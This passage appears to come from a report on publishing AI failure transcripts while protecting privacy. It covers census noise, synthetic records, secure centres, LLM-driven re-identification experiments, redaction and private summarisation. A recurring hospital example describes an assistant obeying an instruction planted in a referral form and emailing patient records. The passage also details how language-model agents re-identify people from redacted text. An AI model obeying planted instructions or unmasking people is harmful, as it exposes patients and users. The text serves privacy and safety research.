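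The system did much better in tests than one would expect from its ε. The team behind the reconstruction applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data, using the settings for the more detailed population tables, and repeated the attack with the commercial data. Among the vulnerable residents, the attack's accuracy fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's mix. Swapping half of all homes reduced it only to 76%. A large ε alone gives little assurance, so a publisher that relies on one also needs to test its release with an attack, although such a test covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of.

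The protection made the data less useful for small places. The team also measured how many records in the protected file matched a real resident on block, sex, age range, race and ethnicity.

| Residents in the block | Agreement after 2010 swapping | Agreement after the 2020 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 74.0% | 8.0% |
| 10–49 | 94.1% | 18.2% |
| 50–99 | 96.5% | 27.2% |
| 100–249 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
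| 250–499 | 98.7% | 52.7% |
| 500–999 | 98.9% | 64.0% |
| 1,000 or more | 99.3% | 77.0% |

Privacy requires low agreement, and a county's totals can be accurate even if few of its individual records are. Errors in individual records matter more in a block of eight people, where every total is small. The Bureau warned users that some blocks would show children living without adults, or more occupied homes than residents, and advised them to combine blocks.

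*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023), an outside study, compared the 2020 method with swapping. It found that the counts from the second step were too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial residents. Making the counts consistent reduced the noise, and the final data was about as accurate as swapped data. The errors were generally no larger than census errors from other causes, but could be relatively large where few people lived.

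### The ban on noise

Users had been working with altered data since 1990, but Desfontaines thinks the new method angered many of them because its openness made its errors impossible to ignore. In June 2026 the Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, banned the method. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) orders the Bureau to prefer coarsening, use suppression only as a last resort and never add noise. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. It also counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the Bureau cannot go back to its 2010 method.

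Critics expect small places to lose the most. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), from an association of public data users, points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and that even county figures may now be hard to publish. It also argues that rounding is often less accurate than noise. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), Bureau officials conceded that the order's ban on noise will make some data impossible to publish. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which is under the same order, is more positive. It was about to adopt noise, but says that grouping and rounding let it publish more data.

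It is too early to say who is right. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order for an indefinite delay to the 2025 American Community Survey. Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that the single-year estimates, the survey's first under the new policy, came out on 29 October. The Census Bureau (2026) expects to release the five-year estimates, which cover smaller places, in January 2027. The dispute already shows that a method can perform about as well as its predecessor and still lose support because people can see its errors. A laboratory that published noisy counts of its own failures would probably face even more suspicion, because it has an obvious interest in making the numbers look small.

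### Synthetic records

In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that agencies release artificial records instead of real ones. An agency would treat everybody it had not surveyed as missing data, fit a statistical model to the people it had surveyed, and use the model to fill in answers for the rest. It would then publish several samples from this artificial population. Analysts could compare the samples to see how much uncertainty the filling-in had added. That year Roderick Little discussed a more limited approach, in which the agency replaces only the sensitive or identifying values in each record. Statisticians now call the two approaches full and partial synthesis. A failure case made by partial synthesis would be a sanitized case, since it is still based on a real episode.

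The Census Bureau used partial synthesis for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which links a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, to tax and benefit records. The Bureau replaced almost every value with one drawn from a model, because hardly any two people have the same earnings history and removing names would not have been enough to protect them. The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database does something similar for more than twenty million American workplaces, showing when each opened and closed, how many people it employed and what it paid them. Businesses are particularly hard to disguise, since anyone in an industry can recognise its largest employer by size alone.

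Synthetic data contains only the relationships that the model captured. If the model left out the effect of divorce on later earnings, a researcher will not find that effect in the synthetic data, however strong it is in the real records. The Bureau therefore offered to check results. A researcher wrote and debugged an analysis on the synthetic file, which had the same variables and layout as the real one, and then sent the program to the Bureau. Staff ran it on the confidential records, checked the output for disclosure and returned it.

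With this arrangement, the synthetic file only has to be good enough for writing a program, and the conclusions come from real data. But it takes staff time, and every result the agency releases reveals a little more about the records. It also needs a synthetic file, and the Bureau cannot publish new ones while the 2026 order stands.

Researchers have two main ways of measuring how good a synthetic file is. One is confidence-interval overlap, which Karr and colleagues proposed in 2006. It compares the answers that the real and synthetic files give to a particular question. The analyst runs the same analysis on both files and finds the range that the two confidence intervals share. The score is the average of the fractions of each interval that this range covers, so identical intervals score 1. Suppose the hospitals estimate what share of their failures began with an uploaded document. The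 real records give an interval of 20% to 30%, and the synthetic ones give 24% to 36%. The shared range, from 24% to 30%, covers 0.6 of the real interval and 0.5 of the synthetic one, so the overlap is 0.55.

The other measure applies to the whole file. An analyst mixes equal numbers of real and synthetic records and trains a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that each record is synthetic. If the two kinds are indistinguishable, every estimate should be close to 0.5. The score is the average squared distance from 0.5. It ranges from 0 to 0.25, which it reaches when every real record gets an estimate of 0 and every synthetic record gets 1. Suppose two real records get estimates of 0.1 and 0.2, and two synthetic ones get 0.8 and 0.9. The squared distances are 0.16, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, so the score is 0.125, which means the classifier can tell the records apart quite well.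 If the estimates were 0.4 and 0.5 for the real records and 0.5 and 0.6 for the synthetic ones, the score would be only 0.005.

Neither measure assesses privacy, since an exact copy of the real records would get a perfect score on both. The classifier score also depends on how good the classifier is, because a weak one will miss differences that a better one would find.

For failure cases, the more serious problem is that a rare event hardly affects either score. Suppose that ten of 10,000 real transcripts show an assistant altering a dose, and that a synthetic collection of the same size has none but is otherwise indistinguishable. Even a classifier that recognises all ten would produce a score of about 0.0001. The overlap for the share of failures that began with an uploaded document could also be almost perfect. Someone who knows about the altered doses has to check for them separately.

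### Secure research centres

In the United States, researchers who want supervised access to real records apply to use a Federal Statistical Research Data Center and swear to keep the data confidential. The 2026 order affects these centres less than it affects the Bureau's own publications. An outside researcher's report from a centre may still use other methods of protection, such as adding noise, if it carries a disclaimer that the views are the researcher's own.

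Many agencies plan this kind of access with the Five Safes, a framework that Felix Ritchie and colleagues developed at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. It divides the decision into five parts.

| Part | What the agency asks | A possible answer for the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A study of how assistants come to obey planted instructions |
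| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Trained university staff who have signed an agreement |
| Safe settings | Does the environment prevent unauthorised use? | A computer at the hospital group without internet access |
| Safe data | How much disclosure risk is left in the records? | Transcripts without names but with the full text of the forms |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anything confidential? | Staff review every table and quotation before it leaves |

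The agency judges the five together, so strictness in one part can make up for risk in another.

Checking outputs is fairly routine when they are statistics. Staff look for figures based on very few people, totals that come mostly from one business, and tables that would reveal something when subtracted from an earlier release. European guidelines suggest at least ten records behind each figure. A regression on thousands of people usually passes easily.

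Text is much harder to check than a statistical table, because a sentence quoted from a chain of thought has no count to compare with a minimum. Someone has to read it and decide whether it could help identify a patient or contains part of a working attack. A secure room also protects attack material less well than private data, because a researcher can remember a one-line instruction and type it out at home, which isn't possible with the records of 10,000 patients.

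Such centres also exclude people. APDU warns of costs, bottlenecks and a lack of staff in rural communities, whose officials may need figures that the Bureau no longer publishes. Small companies that deploy AI agents would face similar obstacles if laboratories kept failure cases in secure rooms.

### What transcripts lack

Census methods depend on fixed variables. The Bureau knew that race and ethnicity on its form had 126 possible combinations, so it could add noise to the count for each one, including the zeros. It could also define an attack precisely, because it knew which facts an attacker would match and which the attack would reveal. Transcripts have no fixed variables. If a holder codes each case under headings such as cause, tool and harm, agency methods apply to the codes but not to the text.

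Population size matters just as much, because the noise that made figures for blocks of eight people almost unrecognisable had little effect on figures for states. The Agent Incident Registry has 487 events, about the size of one large census block, and dividing them by type of failure produces much smaller groups. Statistics on ordinary use of an AI system are more like a census because the total number of conversations can be enormous, but failures are only a small part of that total.

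The agencies also knew what people would do with the data. The Bureau could tune the noise it added so that the data stayed useful for drawing voting districts, and the builders of the SIPP Synthetic Beta knew that economists would study earnings and benefits. But someone investigating an AI failure often doesn't know which line of the transcript matters. A synthetic transcript built around Anthropic's first explanation of its models' attacks might well have left out the evidence against that explanation, which the company later withdrew.

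Agencies can also rely on legal penalties to deter disclosure. In the United States, Census Bureau staff and researchers who take the Bureau's oath can go to prison for wrongfully disclosing census answers. A laboratory that discovers a wrongful disclosure can usually only sue for breach of contract.

The practice of running outsiders' programs on real records transfers best to AI failure cases. A university team could build a monitor using synthetic transcripts, send it to a laboratory, and get back the number of real failures it caught and missed. The synthetic transcripts would need the right format and roughly the right content. The laboratory would have only a few numbers to check, but it would also have to inspect the program in case it hid transcript text in its results. If the monitor missed a failure, someone would have to read the transcript to find out why.

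## Experiments on identifying people in redacted conversations

A hospital that wants to publish a transcript would probably start by deleting names and contact details. Netflix did much the same in 2006, when it released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) calculated how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, singled out 68% of records. Eight ratings singled out 99%, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks.

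These percentages measure how distinctive the records are, not how many subscribers an outsider could name. Dwork and Roth note that Narayanan and Shmatikov matched subscribers with users of IMDb, a public film site. Because of the site's terms of service, they tried only a few dozen of its users. They found two convincing matches and called the result a proof of concept.

The 2008 attack took expertise, but *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of it by giving language models plain instructions and a pool of 1,000 Netflix records. Given two inexact ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method and 53% for Claude 4.5.

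Experiments on conversations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. A reader infers an attribute if he works out from the ferry pilot's transcript that she is over sixty-five. He links two records if he works out that she also wrote another anonymous transcript. He names her only if he can say who she is. Linking leads to naming if one of the two records has her name on it.

### Inferring an attribute

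*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers (456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan). The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weights model that anyone can download and run, to flag messages in which people stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and then removed those messages. The same model then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, starting with the earliest 5%, then the earliest 10%, and so on up to all of them.

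The paper is inconsistent about whether named entities, such as people, places and organisations, were removed. Some passages describe removing them as part of the cleaning, but the methods section describes a program that flagged them in English messages without removing them, for a separate count of what people disclose. This matters most for the country result. If place names stayed in, a question about buses in Lagos would pass the filter and reveal the country.

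Zaman and Garimella scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's guesses of a given answer that are right. Recall is the share of people with that answer whom the model finds. For Pakistan, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.53, so nearly everyone the model placed in Pakistan lived there, but it missed almost half of the Pakistani users. The formula is

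F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which gives 0.69 for Pakistan. An ordinary average would give 0.76. F1 is lower because it penalises a large gap between the two, so a model can't score well by guessing only when it is certain. Weighted F1 averages the scores for all the answers in proportion to how many people have each one.

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
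|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model predicted country well, partly because Brazilians often write in Portuguese. It barely beat the conventional classifier on age, and it put all 59 people aged 45 or over in the wrong bracket. Its explanations relied heavily on stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men.

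When the model ended up guessing a person's country or gender correctly, it typically settled on the right answer within the first 5% of their messages (the median). The volunteers had written roughly a thousand messages each on average, so 5% is around fifty messages, many more than the ferry pilot sent to reschedule an appointment. The gender result is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because a program that always answered "male" would also be right about every man from the start. The median for women was 20%.

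Country and gender alone do not identify anyone. Brazil, for example, has about 100 million women. Inference does more harm when the attribute is private. For 212 of the Indian volunteers, the model also guessed religion from their ChatGPT histories, with a weighted F1 of 0.71. But always guessing "Hindu" would score about the same in a group with the religious mix of India, where roughly 80% of people are Hindu. The study gives good reason to doubt that filtering out self-descriptions makes a long history anonymous, but it shows little about what a stranger could learn from one short transcript.

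### Linking two records

An AI company knows who wrote most of the conversations on its servers. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company could recognise the same people in later, anonymous conversations. The study used WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat, which contains developers' sessions with coding agents. The publishers of both had already filtered out the personal details they detected. An attacker in the company's position knew who had written the older conversations and compared them with the most recent quarter by similarity of meaning.

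The attack correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known WildChat users and for 50% to 75% of the known SWE-Chat users. At the same setting, it wrongly matched up to 10% of the people who were not in the company's records. If half of the anonymous users were not in those records, at least half of the WildChat users it matched could therefore be false matches. The SWE-Chat result is more worrying, though it is based on only about thirty people. Developers may be easier to recognise because they return to the same projects, and AI laboratories have many failure cases involving coding agents.

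In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They searched about 89,000 accounts, after removing names and links from them. Using language models, they found 45% of the people at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% using a method adapted from the Netflix attack. But every profile had a match in the pool, and all of these people had once publicly linked their two accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

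People are much easier to identify when more of their text is available. In another test, Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users who discuss films, split each user's posts into two halves, and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A reader may also link records by accident. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents pairs of small invented tables, one of them anonymous, with one person appearing in both. They asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the person who appeared in both tables in 70% to 80% of these tasks without being asked, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. A well-meaning researcher who has an agent analyse published failure cases could accidentally link records in the same way.

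### Naming a person

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 scientists who seemed to be describing published work and had a model search the web for that work. The model found matching publications for six of them. Some were dissertations, which have a single author, so they identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than fifty cents and took about four minutes.

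Lermen and colleagues later attacked 33 of the same scientists' interviews and judged that they had identified nine. Li's result is 25% of the interviews attacked, or 5% of all the scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up on checking. Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that any of these matches is right, because the researchers had no list of participants. Li points out that the number of matches may also grow as the scientists publish work that was unfinished when they were interviewed.

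Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that it would not attribute anything they shared to them personally. A hospital couldn't give Anthropic's answer for the forty patients in the tool result, because they never agreed to a release.

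Scientists are unusually easy to trace through public information. The best evidence on everyday use of AI comes from Ko and colleagues, who had 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from an internal group of at most twelve people. They selected 30 conversations with private content, replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, and gave them all to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining clues about location, job, research topic and dates across the conversations. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group. Ko and colleagues say such cases show that identification is possible, but not how often it happens.

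Larger tests need people whose identities the researchers already know, and such people tend to be easy to identify. Lermen and colleagues identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and gave 25 wrong answers, but all 338 had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts. Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The best attackers identified 47% to 48% of them. Wen and Li warn against reading this as an estimate for the general population.

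The test is more useful for comparing attacks and defences. Three open-weights models identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without web search, so restricting search tools would not stop every attack. In the six strongest set-ups with search, 18% to 45% of all the names the models proposed were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence. An attacker with thousands of transcripts could therefore act only on the high-confidence names.

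### What name removal misses

Redaction software can remove only the names it finds. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a program trained on one set of clinical notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while simpler dictionary-based tools found 97% of them. A hospital therefore needs to test a tool on its own records.

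In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested how well software finds identifying details in 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Trained staff had marked 5,322 such details. A purpose-built program found 76% of them, and the best language model found 96%. The model still missed 211 details, or about two per note, and 61 of these were local terms such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building. When the researchers told the model to look for such terms, it caught 48 of the 61 but also deleted more harmless text.

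The staff had missed some details too. The language models flagged 414 apparent identifiers that nobody had marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them confirmed every one. A hospital that measures its software against human reviewers may therefore overestimate how safe the redacted text is.

Even if every name is removed, the remaining details can identify a person. Wen and Li tested this on 143 of their artificial interviews, in each of which at least one model had already identified the interviewee. Standard software that masks names, places and organisations lowered the models' average success rate only from 75% to 62%, and 85% of the interviewees were still identified by at least one model. The software changed 0.42% of the characters in the text. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role next to a project and a period of time.

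### Rewriting as a defence

Wen and Li also tried heavier edits on the same interviews. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered the attackers' average success rate to 46%. Replacing the telling details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, and no attacker identified the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews, even though this changed less than 1% of the characters. This method often failed when the editing program had missed another passage with the same detail. Some models also detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the right name.

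False details may also point to the wrong person. Wen and Li found that models that fail to identify the right person often name someone else, and they argue that a defence that redirects suspicion only shifts the harm to another person. The lowest success rate in their test, 22%, came from instructing the attacking model not to identify anyone. A publisher can't use that defence because the attacker writes the instructions.

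In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) measured how much useful information such edits remove. They used 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had matched to a person or a small group. For each interview, they paired facts about the speaker's background with facts about what the speaker said, because an analyst often wants to know which kind of person holds which view. After each edit, a language model judged how much of this paired information a reader could still recover. The table shows the results against the strongest of three attackers.

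| Edit | People identified, of 53 | Paired information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking of names and other entities | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the team's own method | 7 | 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per word | 10 | 59.3% |
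| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA first uses a model with web search to find the details that make a particular interview identifiable. It then masks those passages, drafts several replacements and keeps the one that reveals the least. Its advantage over repeated rewriting suggests that looking for the clues in each text works better than using a fixed list such as age, job and location. The differentially private method protected everyone only by destroying the text. Its ε also covers only one word or fragment of a word at a time, so the guarantee for a whole interview is far weaker.

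The comparison probably makes all the edits look slightly more effective than they are. Li and colleagues chose these interviews because an attack had already worked on them, but no attack works every time, so repeating it would fail on some of them even without new edits. AURA also has no formal guarantee, and better models may defeat it after publication.

A simpler version of AURA, with a fixed list of eight attributes, preserved 75% of the facts about people's backgrounds and 95% of the facts about what they said. This is encouraging for failure cases, because an engineer usually cares more about what the assistant did than about who the patient was. But the measure covers the themes of an interview, not its exact wording, and a failure may depend on a single phrase.

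Rewriting messages was much less effective against linking. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that pushed all messages towards the same formal style and another that replaced identifiers and removed quirks such as emoji and catchphrases. Neither meaningfully changed how many users the attack recognised.

### The hospital's transcript

None of these experiments tested a patient's short exchange with a scheduling assistant, so the hospital can't use their percentages to estimate its own risk. Most patients haven't published a dissertation, and they would give a stranger much less to search for than a scientist does in a long interview. But if a local newspaper once reported the ferry pilot's retirement, her old job, age and district might be enough to find the article. Palacios and colleagues cite an example from Washington State, where news stories were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients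 to hospital records without names or addresses. None of the experiments in this section measured whether the ferry pilot's neighbours would recognise her.

Deleting her name and date of birth is therefore not enough. The hospital could change her details to those of a retired teacher in her sixties with diabetes, and remove the clinic's abbreviations and room names. It would have to make the same changes in the form, the chain of thought and the outgoing email, because one leftover mention of the ferry could still identify her. The planted instruction could still refer to "the condition named above", so a reader would still see why the assistant took it for part of the referral. The hospital can test whether the altered form causes the same failure by giving it to the assistant.

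The hospital should also tell readers which kinds of detail it changed. Otherwise, someone may use the case to study whether certain illnesses make such failures more likely, without knowing that the illness may have been changed. If the same patient appears in several cases, the hospital should avoid giving those cases a common number, since readers could combine clues from the conversations to identify the patient.

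A laboratory that publishes a coding agent's failure may be able to remove fewer identifying details, because a developer's project can both reveal who the developer is and explain what the agent broke. The ferry pilot's job, by contrast, has nothing to do with why the assistant leaked the file.

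## Experiments with summaries, totals and synthetic conversations

When removing the identifying details from a transcript would also remove what explains the failure, the holder can withhold the transcript and publish something derived from it, such as summaries of groups of similar conversations, statistics about them, or artificial conversations written by a model. AI companies already use summaries and statistics to report how people use their products. Most tests of these methods have used ordinary conversations, in which failures are rare.

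### Summaries of similar conversations

Anthropic studies conversations with its Claude models through a tool called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and uses these to sort the conversations into clusters.
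3. Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, and some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

The ferry pilot's conversation might end up in a cluster called "Rescheduling medical appointments". The planted instruction would probably disappear in the first step, because she never asked the assistant to email a file. To find the failure, the hospital would have to add a question such as "Did the assistant do anything the user had not requested?"

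Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. But Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues say would be hard to provide for such detailed text. Its privacy depends largely on how well its models follow instructions.

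Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of the text. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff read every cluster before release and edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them in each study. They kept most clusters that described how people had tried to misuse Claude, but withheld the details of how people had got around its safeguards. This check for hazards was separate from the privacy protections.

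Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released clusters and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project. A similar link would matter more if the summary described a coding agent's failure in a project with only a few developers.

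The specialists worked only from the published clusters. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of Clio to show that someone can sometimes make a summary reveal another user's private information by adding conversations to the collection. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues disagree, and say that the Imperial audit did not rule it out. The attack succeeded more often in smaller collections, so a collection of failures alone, which would be much smaller than Anthropic's, would have less protection.

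Clusters about failures may also be wrong. Anthropic warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one. The labels also tend to be exaggerated, so a correct answer given without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence". The earlier accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not judgements about a model's behaviour. Researchers who can't read the conversations have trouble catching such errors. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters, and it advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. A hospital that used this method might therefore find a large cluster labelled "unauthorised disclosures" even though many of the patients had asked for the email.

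Summaries that quote conversations carry a more obvious risk. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, they repeated planted text from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted items appeared, but in real conversations each one could have exposed a person.

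Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and deleted anything in the summaries that looked like an identifier. None of the planted text appeared, though the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. But the deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted text, and the test counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a description such as "a retired ferry pilot". The rules would also leave a quoted attack in place, because the instruction in the referral form doesn't look like an email address or a phone number.

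### Summaries and statistics with differential privacy

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does a similar job to Clio, but with a formal privacy guarantee. It uses differential privacy to choose cluster centres, then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small. The system samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model labels each one with up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The system then adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing the conversations.

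The last step is post-processing, so nothing the model writes can weaken the guarantee. The summary can't quote the planted instruction, but it also can't explain why the instruction worked. The hospital might learn that a cluster involved "appointment", "form", "email" and "records".

Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Without noise, Urania covered 91% of them. At the weakest privacy setting, with a total ε of 17, it covered 72%. At the strictest, with a total ε of 5, it covered only 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Models comparing the two kinds of summary still preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of trials, but that preference means little because both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

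Urania's unit of privacy is one conversation. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that someone with several conversations can affect both the clustering and the statistics for several clusters.

A system can preserve more detail if analysts say in advance what they want to know. In *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the analysts' questions into the columns of a table, such as the topic of a conversation and the kind of answer the assistant gave. The system then uses differential privacy to publish artificial rows that roughly preserve the totals and relationships in the real table. In a test, a model answered questions about WildChat, the public collection of chats, using only the published material. It was right 53% to 63% of the time with SHIP and 6% to 7% with Urania. The comparison favours SHIP because it was designed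 to answer such questions, while Urania is meant for exploring a collection. SHIP did no better at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, so noise was probably not its main source of error.

SHIP did badly when the order of events mattered. Chen and colleagues tried to record the sequence of topics in artificial conversations. Even at ε = 10, the published data contained too many short sequences and lost the long ones, because few conversations follow the same long path. The hospital's failure is also a sequence, in which the assistant reads a form, searches a folder and emails a list. A table could show that all three steps happened without showing that the first led to the others.

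Google has since used Urania on a much larger collection, 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with its Nano Banana models (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM ...*). The researchers published only statistics and cluster descriptions, and report a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, which means one conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely. They could still describe broad patterns. For example, in nearly 80% of the conversations about social media images, users asked for people in the picture.

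The noise prevented precise comparisons of how complex people's language was in different categories. Other gaps came from what the team had decided not to look at:

- Nobody read the conversations, so nobody could check the model's labels against them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their results as showing directions and rough rankings.
- The analysis covered text and not images, so it shows what people asked for but not what they got.
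- It treated each conversation separately, so it can't show whether people change how they write prompts as they gain experience.

Missing outputs would be a much bigger problem in a study of failures, because a failure is something the system did. The study also used a random sample, which helps keep ε low because a conversation outside the sample can't affect the results. The sample would probably not include an incident that happened only once, so that incident would be lost before anyone added noise.

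### Generating private text

A synthetic transcript could show the order of events, which a table leaves out. To generate one with differential privacy, the holder of the real transcripts can train a model on them, combine the predictions a model makes from them, or use them to choose among texts a model has already written.

Training a model in this way is called private fine-tuning. In ordinary training, software calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers so that each transcript becomes more likely. In private training, the software limits the size of the adjustment from any one transcript, adds the adjustments together, and adds noise before it changes the model. It repeats this many times, and each step uses some of the privacy budget. The finished model can then write any number of transcripts without using more of the budget.

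Private inference leaves the model unchanged. The holder gives the model several real transcripts separately, combines its predictions for the next word, and adds randomness before choosing one. Each generated word uses some of the privacy budget, so *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to these methods, considers private inference suitable only for short texts. A transcript with 1,881 actions, like the one that Anthropic released, would be far too long.

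In private evolution, a model first writes a batch of candidates without seeing any real transcripts. The holder matches each real transcript to the candidate it most resembles, counts the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the counts. The model then writes variations on the candidates with the highest counts, and the process repeats. This needs only ordinary access to a model. The guide recommends private evolution for small collections or an ε below 1, and fine-tuning for large collections. Most collections of failures are small, which suits private evolution, but a candidate resembling an unusual failure would get few matches, and the model might not write such a candidate at all.

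Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *SynBench*, compared four generators on nine collections of medical, legal and financial text. They trained classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on real text. One collection consists of short passages from cancer research, labelled with the biological processes they describe. These are the F1 scores of one classifier on that collection, out of 100:

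| What the classifier learned from | No privacy protection | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 71.7 | – |
| Synthetic text from a fine-tuned model | 48.2 | 11.6 |
| Synthetic text from private evolution | 11.0 | 7.1 |

Always choosing the most common label would score 9.1, so this classifier learned almost nothing from the private versions. Results varied between collections, and none of the four generators was best on all of them. Even without privacy protection, synthetic text was rarely as useful as real text.

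Other tests have made private text look better because they were too easy. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often test private text by training a model to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, which modern models can do without any training. They instead used facts the model could not already know, taken from recent news and from a world of fictional creatures. The main tests covered facts that appeared in about 200 records or more, so that differential privacy would not require hiding them. The team generated synthetic text from these records, trained a model on it and asked the model about the facts.

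Synthetic text without privacy protection passed on much of the knowledge. The private methods generally did not, even at an ε of 100, and models trained on text from private evolution did no better than guessing. The published examples use small models, so larger ones may do better. But the result suggests that synthetic transcripts may not convey a new kind of failure even when it isn't rare. A failure that affected 200 patients would easily pass the threshold of 14 for publishing a category at ε = 1. A generator might still not show how it worked, and instead write convincing transcripts of failures that were already well known.

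### Testing whether a record left a trace

A membership test measures whether someone who reads the synthetic text can tell whether a particular record was in the original data. In the hospital's case, the reader might try to work out whether the ferry pilot's conversation was one of the failure cases.

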